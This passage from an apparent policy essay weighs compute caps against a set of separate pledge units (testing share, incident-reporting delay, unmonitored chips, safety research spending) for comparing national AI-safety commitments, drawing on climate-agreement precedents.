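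Finke accepts that a cap alone would not pause AI and treats the cap as a limit that governments adjust. In his example, governments set up a new organisation at the start of a fixed period, and after that period it specifies the conditions under which AI development can safely go ahead. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with a year under the Paris Agreement. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so a country could respond before an outsider caught up.

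Caps in the same unit are easy to compare on a given day, since a limit of 10²³ operations is stricter than one of 10²⁴. But choosing the number is largely guesswork. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulation at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A cap also can't be used to measure what Country B's larger budget is worth. Compute could be a common unit for one kind of pledge, a cap on compute, if governments were willing to make it, but none of the major AI powers has yet done so.

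### Several units instead of one

Governments that won't accept a cap could divide AI safety into a few areas and agree on a unit for each. Climate pledges offer a partial precedent, because analysts can compare two countries' solar targets in gigawatts without converting them into tonnes. Each AI unit would also need its own rule for combining results.

| Area | Possible unit | How to combine results |
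|---|---|---|
| Testing | Share of a developer's large models tested before release | Take the lowest share |
| Incident reporting | Days from discovery to notification | Take the longest delay |
| Chip monitoring | Chips in large clusters outside monitored facilities | Add them up |
| Safety research | Public spending in constant prices | Add it up |

These units would restore some of what the tonne provides. The secretariat could publish a world total for unmonitored chips and compare it with an agreed goal of zero. It could name the developer with the lowest testing share, instead of reporting an average that hides it. When technology changed, governments could replace one unit, such as the testing share, and keep the others.

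Letting every government choose its units would undermine the system, because a government with a generous research budget and poor testing would report only the budget. Countries with a frontier developer would therefore have to report in all the units, while others could choose the ones that applied to them. The requirement would be stricter than the Paris rules, but it would affect only a few countries.

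Like the scores of Country A and Country B, most of these units would still measure activity rather than safety, so reviewers would also have to examine the quality of the tests.

Four units would also fail to produce a single ranking. An analyst could combine them into an index, but the ranking would then depend on the weights, as it does when economists combine several measures of climate effort. If a country tested all its models but doubled its unmonitored chips, other governments would see one number improve and another worsen, and would have to argue about which mattered more.
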